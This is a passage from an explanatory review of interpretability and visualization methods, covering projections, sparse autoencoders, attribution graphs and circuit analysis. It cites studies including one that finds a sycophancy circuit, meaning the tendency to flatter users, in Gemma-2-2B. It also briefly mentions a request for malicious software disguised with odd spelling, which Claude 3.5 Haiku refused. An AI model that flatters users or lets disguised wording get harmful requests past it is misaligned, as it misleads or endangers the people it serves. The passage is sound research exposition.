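Distortion is unavoidable, but a tool can report how much there is. De Bodt and colleagues measured it in two ways. The local measure is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest on the page. The global measure is the correlation between the original distances and the distances on the page. Across four data sets, t-SNE had the best local scores, and PCA and multidimensional scaling had the best global ones. A reader can use these scores to choose a method for a task, such as t-SNE for finding similar items or PCA for comparing distances between groups.

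It is harder to judge whether a particular projection is good enough, because the best possible score for the data is usually unknown. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) raise the same problem with stress, a common measure of distortion, in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, where they ask what a stress of 0.2 means.

Their paper addresses a more specific problem, in which an analyst expects certain clusters, such as one for each handwritten digit, and they don't appear. The fault could lie in the first half of the method, which links each point to its neighbours, or in the second half, which arranges the points on the page. Van der Hoorn and colleagues test the first half without drawing anything. For each point, precision is the share of its links, weighted by strength, that lead to points with the same label. If a 7 has a link of strength 0.8 to another 7 and one of strength 0.2 to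 a 1, its precision is 0.8. Its recall is the share of all the other 7s that it is linked to.

If precision is low, many links join points with different labels, and rearranging the dots is unlikely to separate the clusters. The analyst needs a different number of neighbours, a different distance measure or different data. If most links join points with the same label but the clusters are still missing, the problem is the arrangement on the page. The test needs labels, so it can't help someone who is exploring data without knowing what groups to expect.

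### When many runs agree

t-SNE and UMAP also involve chance, which a single picture doesn't show. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each, with the same settings. The researchers rotated, shifted and scaled the results to match as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences. Some data sets gave almost the same picture every time, but for others, such as a set of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

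The remedy is an ensemble, a collection of runs that the tool combines or displays together. The simplest display puts each point at its median position and uses colour to show how much it moves between runs. This prevents an analyst from choosing a favourite run, but it can hide real alternatives. If a point joins one cluster in 51 runs and another in 49, its median position will probably be in the first cluster, and the colour will show only that it moves, not where.

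The researchers tried four other displays:

- Small copies of several runs side by side make changes in the clusters visible, but it is hard to follow one point through them.
- Ellipses show how far each point strays from its average position.
- Lines trace the movement of points from one run to the next.
- Density contours show which clusters persist, at the cost of individual points.

They did not test which of these readers understand best.

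Agreement between runs can also mislead. The researchers drew points at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution, a single round cloud with no clusters. UMAP showed dense patches and gaps, and the median of 1,000 runs looked almost exactly like any single run. An analyst who reran UMAP as a check would have become more confident in a pattern that came from noise.

Rerunning the program changes only its random choices, so any accidental gaps between the data points remain. To find out whether a pattern depends on such accidents, the analyst has to change the data. The researchers did this by adding a little random noise or leaving out some of the points before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% of the data's standard deviation reduced the false patterns and had little effect on the average quality scores. Stronger noise worsened the local scores but improved several of the global ones.

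Ensembles fit easily into the pipeline. The transformation produces many positions for each point instead of one, and the designer maps the spread of those positions to colour, size or lines. Ensembles are as useful for data about blood cells or news stories as for activations.

### The next layer may use a different distance

Every projection starts from a distance between rows, and the choice of distance is partly arbitrary even for ordinary data. Changing one column from metres to millimetres makes it count 1,000 times as much. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) are 12.7 apart in straight-line distance but identical under cosine distance, which compares only directions. De Bodt and colleagues advise choosing a distance that suits the subject.

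Activations raise a further problem, because another part of the model uses them. Suppose a layer has two units and the next layer uses only the first. Take three activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (1, 10), C = (−1, 0).

Activations A and B are 10 apart, while A and C are 2 apart, so a map would show A beside C and far from B. But the next layer receives 1 for both A and B and −1 for C, so it treats A the same as B and differently from C.

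Quality measures and ensembles can't detect this. The three points already lie in a plane, so an ordinary scatterplot shows every distance exactly and would get a perfect score. Using PCA to reduce them to a single axis would be worse. The second unit has 25 times the variance of the first, so the axis would run almost entirely along the second unit, which the next layer ignores.

Something similar happens in trained networks. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a model that had to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The last step was the same kind of yes-or-no classification for both. In the layer just before it, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A PCA plot of that layer would mostly show the easy feature, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the hard one contributed little to the model's output.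 *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) had already distinguished a feature's share of the variance from its computational role, which is what the feature contributes to the output once the model has computed it. Two features can have the same computational role even if their shares of the variance are very different.

Unlike the metres-and-millimetres problem, how many years' difference should count as much as one point of quality depends on what the viewer wants, not on any fact about films. For activations, the weights of the next layer partly determine which differences matter. If the layer first multiplies its input by a table of weights W, then two activations x and y produce the same output when W(x − y) = 0. An analyst could therefore measure distance as ‖W(x − y)‖. In the example, W = (1, 0), which puts A and B at distance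 0 and A and C at distance 2.

This correction covers only the first calculation in the next layer, and what happens afterwards depends on the input. In many networks, later layers also receive the same activations directly and may use the unit that the next layer ignores. An analyst may also want to know what information a layer contains, whether or not the model uses it, and ordinary distance may be reasonable for that purpose. So there is no single correct map of a layer, but one meant to show which inputs the model treats alike needs a distance that depends on how the model uses the activations.

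The Activation Atlas partly addresses this by estimating how much each cell supports each class. The estimate doesn't alter UMAP's layout, but readers can see when two neighbouring cells support different classes. They can also fade out cells that contribute little to a chosen class. For "fireboat", this leaves separate patches of windows, cranes and water in a middle layer.

### Projections as sources of hypotheses

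Critics have compared two-dimensional projections to reading tea leaves, and the strict view is that researchers should stop using them. De Bodt and colleagues defend projections as a way to notice things that nobody was looking for. Their examples include a cluster of retracted papers in a map of biomedical abstracts. Projections have also exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels. A distorted picture does little harm in such cases, because the researcher can check the papers or the samples.

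The review's 21 authors include the inventor of UMAP and several other developers of projection methods, so they are not neutral. But they attach strict conditions to their defence, telling researchers to test every hypothesis independently, avoid further calculations on two-dimensional positions, and not use a projection to support a definitive claim.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted citations in 21,249 papers and closely read 71 from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Among the 71, the most common method was PCA, and the most common task was comparing clusters, which appeared in 65%. Some researchers explored the data and then tested what they found, while others first checked that known groups separated in the plot and then explored further. The most common approach was to treat the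 plot itself as confirmation. In one study, researchers measured honeys with an "electronic tongue" and took the separation of the dots as evidence that the device could identify which flowers the honey came from.

Cashman and colleagues also found papers that interpreted the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances, gave meaning to the quadrants of a plot, or ran statistical tests on the projected positions. Visualization specialists make similar mistakes. Jeon and colleagues found that 75 of 136 visual analytics papers used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for unsuitable tasks such as comparing distances between clusters. More than 40% gave no reason for choosing their method. In interviews, three researchers said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise anything else.

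A plot can also miss a separation that exists in the data. In one of the chemistry papers, PCA failed to distinguish three species of turmeric, but a method that used the species labels succeeded. To test whether groups are separable, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the original columns. The classifier has to separate the groups in samples it wasn't trained on, because with enough columns it can separate almost any groups in the training samples by chance.

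With a model, an analyst can also test a hypothesis by changing the input. Carter and colleagues did this using a variant of the atlas that compared "grey whale" with "great white shark". A feature's horizontal position showed how much more it supported one class than the other, and t-SNE set only the vertical position. One feature on the shark side looked like both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums. They predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify it as a shark. When they pasted in a small baseball, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger ball, the answer became "baseball".

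They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five. When they used the best patch size and corner for each photograph, they succeeded about half the time. They also compared each patch with one of random noise to check whether covering part of the photograph was enough to change the answer.

The experiment supports the claim about baseballs and sharks, at least for this network, but it doesn't test whether UMAP's or t-SNE's layout is accurate. The horizontal axis, which measured something about the model, gave a clue to the size of the effect. In a comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", the pictures of noodles were nearer the middle of the plot, and adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan had less effect.

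## What changes when the tool shows a model's internals?

The maps of activations in the previous section started from a table with one column for each unit. This table is easy to produce, but its columns mean much less than those of an ordinary table. Everyone knows what a film's year is, whereas the activation of unit 217 may rise for several unrelated reasons. Readers may not be able to interpret a chart of that activation, even if it is accurate. So before drawing a model's internals, a designer has to decide what the items in the picture should be.

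### Why a unit makes a poor column

One likely reason units respond to unrelated patterns is superposition. A network can represent more learned features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

Suppose a layer of a language model has two units and three learned features, for cats, cars and poems. Each learned feature is a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across the units:

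cats = (1, 0), cars = (0, 1), poems = (0.6, 0.8).

A text about a cat activates only unit 1, a text about a car activates only unit 2, and a poem activates both. Unit 1 therefore responds to both cats and poems, and no choice of colour or layout will separate the two in a chart of unit 1. The overlap is also a problem for the network, because a text with a cat at strength 0.6 and a car at strength 0.8 produces the same activations as a poem. This does little harm as long as cats and cars seldom appear together.

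Larger parts of a network have the same problem. The attention head that HeadVis examined, for instance, had three unrelated functions.

### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualization is the best-known way to find out what a unit in an image model responds to. A program starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats this many times. Extra rules favour smooth, natural-looking images, because without them the result usually looks like static. The Activation Atlas made its small synthetic pictures with the same method, but each picture was made to activate a direction across many units instead of a single unit.

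The result shows one input that excites the unit strongly, which may differ from the inputs that usually excite it. For a unit that responds to both cats and cars, the image might show only a cat. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much such images help. People studied reference images for a unit and then judged which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%.

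Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). They built networks whose feature visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the units responded to photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images quite differently from real ones. A striking visualization is therefore a reason to test a unit on photographs, but it cannot replace that test.

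For language models, tools usually show text passages that activate a unit or learned feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also call these collections "feature visualizations", though nobody synthesises the passages. They can also mislead. When the researchers studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, they could check each learned feature on all 10,000 possible sums. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" from text passages alone. The check showed that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, as a step towards the answer, and did not respond to other sums ending in 5, such as 12 + 13. Few topics allow a complete check, so similar mistakes elsewhere are harder to catch.

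### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns directions, like those for cats, cars and poems, from a large collection of activations. It approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of learned feature i, aᵢ is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. The strengths are never negative, and most are zero. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

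One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the strengths from x. The other half adds up the directions to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × penalty.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty grows as more strengths become nonzero or as they get larger, and α sets the penalty's weight.

In the example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) has two perfect reconstructions, 1 × poems and 0.6 × cats + 0.8 × cars. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so training favours the first. If cats and cars rarely occur together, that is right for most texts but wrong for a text that mentions both. The preference for few features is an assumption about the network, and every table made with the autoencoder depends on it.

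A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, k. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k largest positive scores as strengths and sets the rest to zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 with 16,384 features and a limit of 64. These turn each token's activation from a row of 768 numbers into a row of 16,384, of which at most 64 are nonzero. The table is much wider, but for each token a reader only has to look at a short list of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning.

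The size of the dictionary affects what the columns mean. If the example's dictionary contained only cats and cars, the table would record every poem as 0.6 cats and 0.8 cars. The reconstruction error would be zero even though the labels would be wrong. A larger dictionary might instead divide poems into love poems and war poems, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with a related type of network. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a learned feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew. A general feature can also stop activating on cases that a more specific feature covers, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

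Filtering, one of the most basic operations in the pipeline, can give incomplete results on a table of learned features. Selecting the column labelled "American cities" may leave out the two best-known cities without warning, whereas selecting "comedy" in a table of films returns every film with that label.

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is a part of the activation that no column records. A tool can store it, but because it has no label, readers can only see how large it is.

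### Do the same features come back?

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its seed, the setting that determines the random numbers training starts from, so they aren't simply facts about the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features when the seeds differed. They concluded that such a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

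Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations to see which features reappear across runs. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figure may come from the model, the dictionary size or the autoencoder type, and neither figure applies to autoencoders in general.

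The unstable features mattered less. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often (39% against 11%). But the unstable features were not pure noise, because together those from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, though each autoencoder divided it differently. A reader can therefore trust that there is something in the region without trusting any individual unstable feature.

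A plausible label is weak evidence that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produced features with plausible automatic descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result, in which a sentiment classifier worked on a random network.

### Exploring how features relate

Nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of features, even good ones. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that starts from a list of concepts the user cares about, such as animals and foods. It retrieves the features whose written descriptions are similar to those words and shows them in several linked views.

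One view is a UMAP projection, which has the distortions described in the previous section. The view beside it is a network called a ball mapper graph. The program draws balls of a chosen radius around selected features in the original high-dimensional space until the balls cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not in the projection, while the network kept them in the same node. Another node, on the boundary between food and animals, contained sugar, honey and bee.

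The network doesn't have to fit every distance between features onto a flat page, but the radius determines which features count as neighbours. The tool also finds features through their automatically written descriptions, so a feature with a bad description may never appear. Yan and colleagues present a few examples, which show the kind of pattern a user could find but not how often users would find one.

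### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show how they produce the output. An attribution graph is an attempt to show this for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one in six steps.

The first step is to train a replacement model. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually has a block of ordinary units, the MLP, which processes each token separately. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place, but the MLP then mixes them in complicated ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of learned features that predicts the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training again rewards accurate predictions and few active features.

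Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a model that is easier to interpret but less accurate. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active for each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

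Next, the program runs the original model on the chosen prompt and records which features are active. It adds error nodes, which supply the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and fixes the attention weights at their values in the original model. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. That agreement comes from the corrections, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

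The third step estimates the links. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

link from s to t = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of the source feature s, and w is how much the input to the target t rises for each unit of that activation. If aₛ is 2 and w is 0.25, the link has a strength of 0.5. Negative links reduce the target's input. All the links into a feature, including those from words in the prompt and from error nodes, add up to the input it receives. Error nodes have no incoming links, so a reader who traces a path back to one can go no further.

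Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The fourth step, pruning, removes most of them according to their influence on the output. The program ignores the signs of the links and scales those into each node to add up to 1. It stores the results in a table A and calculates

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A covers direct links, A² covers paths of two links, and so on. If a feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a second feature, which supplies 0.3 of the input to the output, that path adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the first feature's influence. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them to keep the graph readable.

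Researchers do the last two steps mostly by hand. They label the features by reading text passages and looking at which words each feature promotes, then group features with similar roles. In a graph of how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers put them in one box because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

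### What a cut-off removes

An output might have four links leading into it, with strengths of 0.50, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.09. Some programs remove every link below a fixed strength, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Others add links, strongest first, until their combined strength reaches a chosen share of the total.

| Rule | Links in the diagram | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|
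| Strength of at least 0.05 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.11, 0.09 | 100% |
| Strength of at least 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.11 | 91% |
| Strength of at least 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30 | 80% |
| Strongest links that reach 80% | 0.50, 0.30 | 80% |
| Strongest links that reach 90% | 0.50, 0.30, 0.11 | 91% |

With a cut-off of 0.10, the diagram shows the third link but not the fourth, although they are almost equally strong. If a small change in wording swapped their strengths, the diagram would show the fourth link instead. Feature splitting can also remove a link. If a larger dictionary splits the third link's source into two features, with link strengths of 0.06 and 0.05, both links fall below the cut-off and the diagram omits the whole contribution.

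Changing the node threshold has a large effect on real graphs. For another prompt that asked for an acronym, raising it from 70% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 27 to 236. A score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph explained rose from 0.58 to 0.87. The smaller graph is easier to read but less complete, and a reader who sees only one graph can't tell what the other would show.

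### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin.

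The graph contained two routes to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a shortcut that skipped Texas. If the model uses the longer route, changing the Texas features should change the answer.

The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

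This is good evidence that the Texas features affect the answer, especially since the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. It is weaker evidence about the strength of each link, because the researchers got clear results by pushing features to negative multiples of their original values instead of setting them to zero. Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't an American state sometimes took an even stronger push. The method also guaranteed some of the changes inside the model, so the change in the output, which it didn't guarantee, is more informative.

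Ameisen and colleagues also tested the links more systematically by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the graph's estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the adjusted replacement. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over the following layers, so short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

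Some graphs omit a key step in the model's computation. Asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature for option B led to the answer "B". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on attention, which the method takes as given. HeadVis, which breaks attention weights into learned features, addresses part of this gap. In another case, someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

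### Features that switch on and off

A link is an estimate for features that are already active, but an intervention can activate others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with TopK autoencoders, which keep only a limited number of the most strongly activated features.

Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, their strengths are (5.0, 3.0, 0). An intervention in an earlier layer then changes the second score to 2.9 and the third to 3.1, so the new strengths are (5.0, 0, 3.1). A standard graph keeps the same features active, so it predicts (5.0, 2.9, 0). It misses nearly all of the change in the strengths, even though it predicts the small changes in the scores correctly.

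Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where it would switch on or off. The study used five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on small language models from the Pythia family, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Setting one feature to zero in the earlier layer changed which features were active in the later layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the total change on average, measured by squared size.

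The proposed remedy, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the highest scores again. On the main pair of autoencoders, the median error was 0.739 with the standard graph and 0.121 with the margin graph, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

Li then tested whether these better predictions also explained the model's behaviour better. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject of a sentence. Li put each graph's predicted strengths back into the model and compared the resulting change in the model's preference with the change the real intervention caused. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

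When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction jumps, but the model's own activation may barely move because an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the jump. Li's test held that error fixed, so nothing cancelled the jump. Much of the switching therefore happens in the autoencoder rather than in the model it describes.

The test of behaviour covered one task and one pair of autoencoders. Switching also mattered far less in an autoencoder without a limit on the number of active features, accounting for 5% of the change. Ameisen and colleagues also set no such limit, though each of their features can jump from zero at a threshold. A reader needs to know what a graph is meant to predict, because the graph that better predicted the features was worse at predicting the output.

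### Do circuits agree?

A circuit is a set of parts of a model, and the links between them, that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers often measure the agreement between two circuits by dividing the number of items they share by the total number of distinct items across both. In the cut-off example, two diagrams that differ only in whether they show the third or the fourth link share two links out of four, so their overlap is 0.5, even though the link strengths behind the two diagrams may be almost identical.

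*CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B twice, using different random samples of examples. The links overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. But the average directions of the features in each circuit were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. More data can also improve agreement between repeated runs. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studied image models, agreement rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128.

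Li's margins explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because much of the apparent disagreement came from features just below the cut-off. Li rewrote the graph from one seed's autoencoders in terms of another seed's features and reproduced 85% of it, measured by squared size. Using only the second seed's active features lowered this to 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to switching on recovered nearly three-quarters of the drop.

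Changing the method has a larger effect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two circuit-finding methods on six tasks and five language models. (Michael Li is not the Li who studied margins.) When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The circuits that the same method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

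Li and Subramani also compared circuits across prompts. With heads and MLPs as nodes, most of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts for that task (a median of 89% with one method and 78% with the other). But these circuits were not very specific to the task, because removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. With individual MLP units as nodes, the circuits were much more specific, but the recurring share fell to about 4%. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, learned features were about as specific as units and only slightly more consistent.

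Some of the variation between prompts is probably real. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits without a replacement model, by finding the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does. They mainly had models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended more on the wording. Across four languages, the same parts of a model often carried different signals. The circuits were more alike for more closely related languages, which random errors in the method would be unlikely to produce.

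Graphs for different prompts may also share a core of common features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined how models represent concepts such as toxicity, and found that the graphs' peripheral features differed from prompt to prompt. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6–21 times as often as a random feature. One graph is therefore a poor basis for a claim about how a model handles a whole task, but features that recur in many graphs are a better basis.

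A common test of a circuit removes everything outside it and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. The result depends on what replaces the removed parts, as it does in the Deletion test for attribution scores. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods, and their software reports results from several tests instead of a single score.

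### A harder transformation or a second model?

An attribution graph can be described as an ordinary product of the pipeline. A long transformation turns the source data into two tables, one of nodes and one of links, and drawing them takes no new theory. The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer also removed nodes, grouped the rest and merged links. On this reading, showing a model's internals makes data transformation much harder, but it remains the same kind of step.

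Some tools draw a second model that the analyst has built to stand in for the original. A reader can check a link in TensorFlow's graph against the program, but a link in an attribution graph belongs to the replacement model, and the choice of replacement can change the graph's shape. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew graphs with two kinds of replacement. When each feature could contribute to only one layer, the graph had a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the graph hides this.

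The second reading is better for deciding whether to believe a graph. Like any summary of data, a graph can be incomplete or badly chosen, but it also implies what would happen if someone changed the model, and that prediction can be false. In Li's experiment, for example, much of the change in the table of features had no counterpart in the model. The first reading still describes the software correctly, and it is enough for counting active features. But the classical pipeline has no step that compares the tables with a working system, because most source data have no behavior for a table to predict.

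Tools could display a score for this fit beside the diagram and mark the links that someone has tested by intervention. Ameisen and colleagues already calculate how much of a graph's influence passes through features and how much comes from error nodes. On one prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the layer-by-layer graph scored 0.37 on a measure that is higher for more complete explanations from prompt to output. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* already lets users calculate a graph, view it and change its features to see how the output changes.

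There is also direct evidence that learned features are useful items to draw. A diagram with separate boxes is most helpful if the boxes' effects roughly add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of the 16 most active features and measured the effect on the output, in 18 combinations of model and task. Adding up the features' separate effects ranked new subsets almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.978, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.996. In all 18 cases, learned features came closer to adding up than arbitrary directions in the same space. Simple addition worked less well when the researchers used several features together to steer a model's answers, with a correlation of 0.587, or 0.779 with pairs.

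The best argument for the graphs is that they can show researchers that their expectations were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But the graph linked the last word to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green" at that point, the last word changed. Doing the same at later positions had no effect.

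Such successes are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other poems or the replacement model had missed the planning. A researcher can test a path that appears in a graph with an intervention, but a missing path is much weaker evidence, because the mechanism could be in an error node, in the fixed attention weights or among the links that pruning removed.

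## Does interaction change the view, the data or the model?

Researchers tested the Dallas graph by suppressing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and running the model again. Zooming in on the same graph doesn't run the model. Both are interactions, but only the first produces new results from the model, so users need to know what a tool recomputes when they click, drag or type.

A user can change the view of stored results, run the model on a new or altered input, or change the model itself.

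| Action | Example | What the tool has to recompute | Earlier findings at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the view of stored results | Enlarging one attention head's thumbnail in BertViz | The view, and also the tables and marks if the user filters or regroups the results | None about the model |
| Run the model on another input | Raising the capital gains in one person's record in Google's What-If Tool | The output for that record and any scores based on it, then the tables, marks and view | Generalisations from the inputs tried so far |
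| Change the model | Splitting a node of a decision tree in BaobabView | Outputs and scores for every input the change could affect, then everything drawn from them | Anything learned about the old model |

BaobabView is one of the tools that Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017) review in *What you see is what you can change*. It draws a decision tree, a model that classifies cases by applying a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above a threshold. Users can split or merge the nodes and move the thresholds.

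For the single unit used earlier to compare attribution methods, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the removal method gave both inputs a score of 0.5 at (1, 0.5). Sorting or enlarging the bars changes neither score. If the user raises x₂ to 1, the output and both scores become 1, but the old scores are still correct for the old input.

If the user changes the model by replacing the constant −1 with −0.5, the output for the original input (1, 0.5) becomes 1. Removing x₁ lowers it to 0 and removing x₂ lowers it to 0.5, so the scores are 1 and 0.5. The two inputs mattered equally in the old model but not in the new one, even though their values are unchanged.

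Some findings still hold after such a change. For example, both versions of the unit give 0 for the input (0, 0). Changing one question in a decision tree affects only the cases that reach it, so a tool can keep the other results. In a neural network, a single weight may affect almost any input, so it is safest to recompute everything.

### When dragging a dot changes the model

A user's gesture doesn't always show whether it changes the view, the data or the model. In many programs, dragging a dot only moves the dot. ForceSPIRE, a tool for exploring collections of documents, places documents with similar vocabulary near each other. When a user drags two documents together, the program treats them as more similar, adjusts the weights it gives to words, and may rearrange other documents as a result.

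"Semantic interaction", as designers call it, lets people who know the subject but not the mathematics adjust a model by, for example, dragging items in the view. But they can easily change the model by accident, or forget that the clusters on screen partly reflect an earlier drag. Sacha and colleagues point out that navigating a view or changing its colours usually does not affect the underlying machine learning, while other actions in the same window trigger a recalculation.

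"What-if" can also mean changing or removing data points, often followed by retraining. This is different from giving an altered record to a finished model. If a bank deletes one customer from the training data and retrains the model, the weights change, and the decisions about other customers may change too. If the bank instead edits the customer's record and runs the existing model on it, the weights stay the same.

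### What-if analysis

Altering an input can answer a question that filtering can't. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000 and ignores savings. Ten people apply:

| Applicants | Incomes, in thousands | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five with savings | 60, 55, 50, 45, 30 | 4 of 5 |
| Five without savings | 50, 35, 30, 25, 20 | 1 of 5 |

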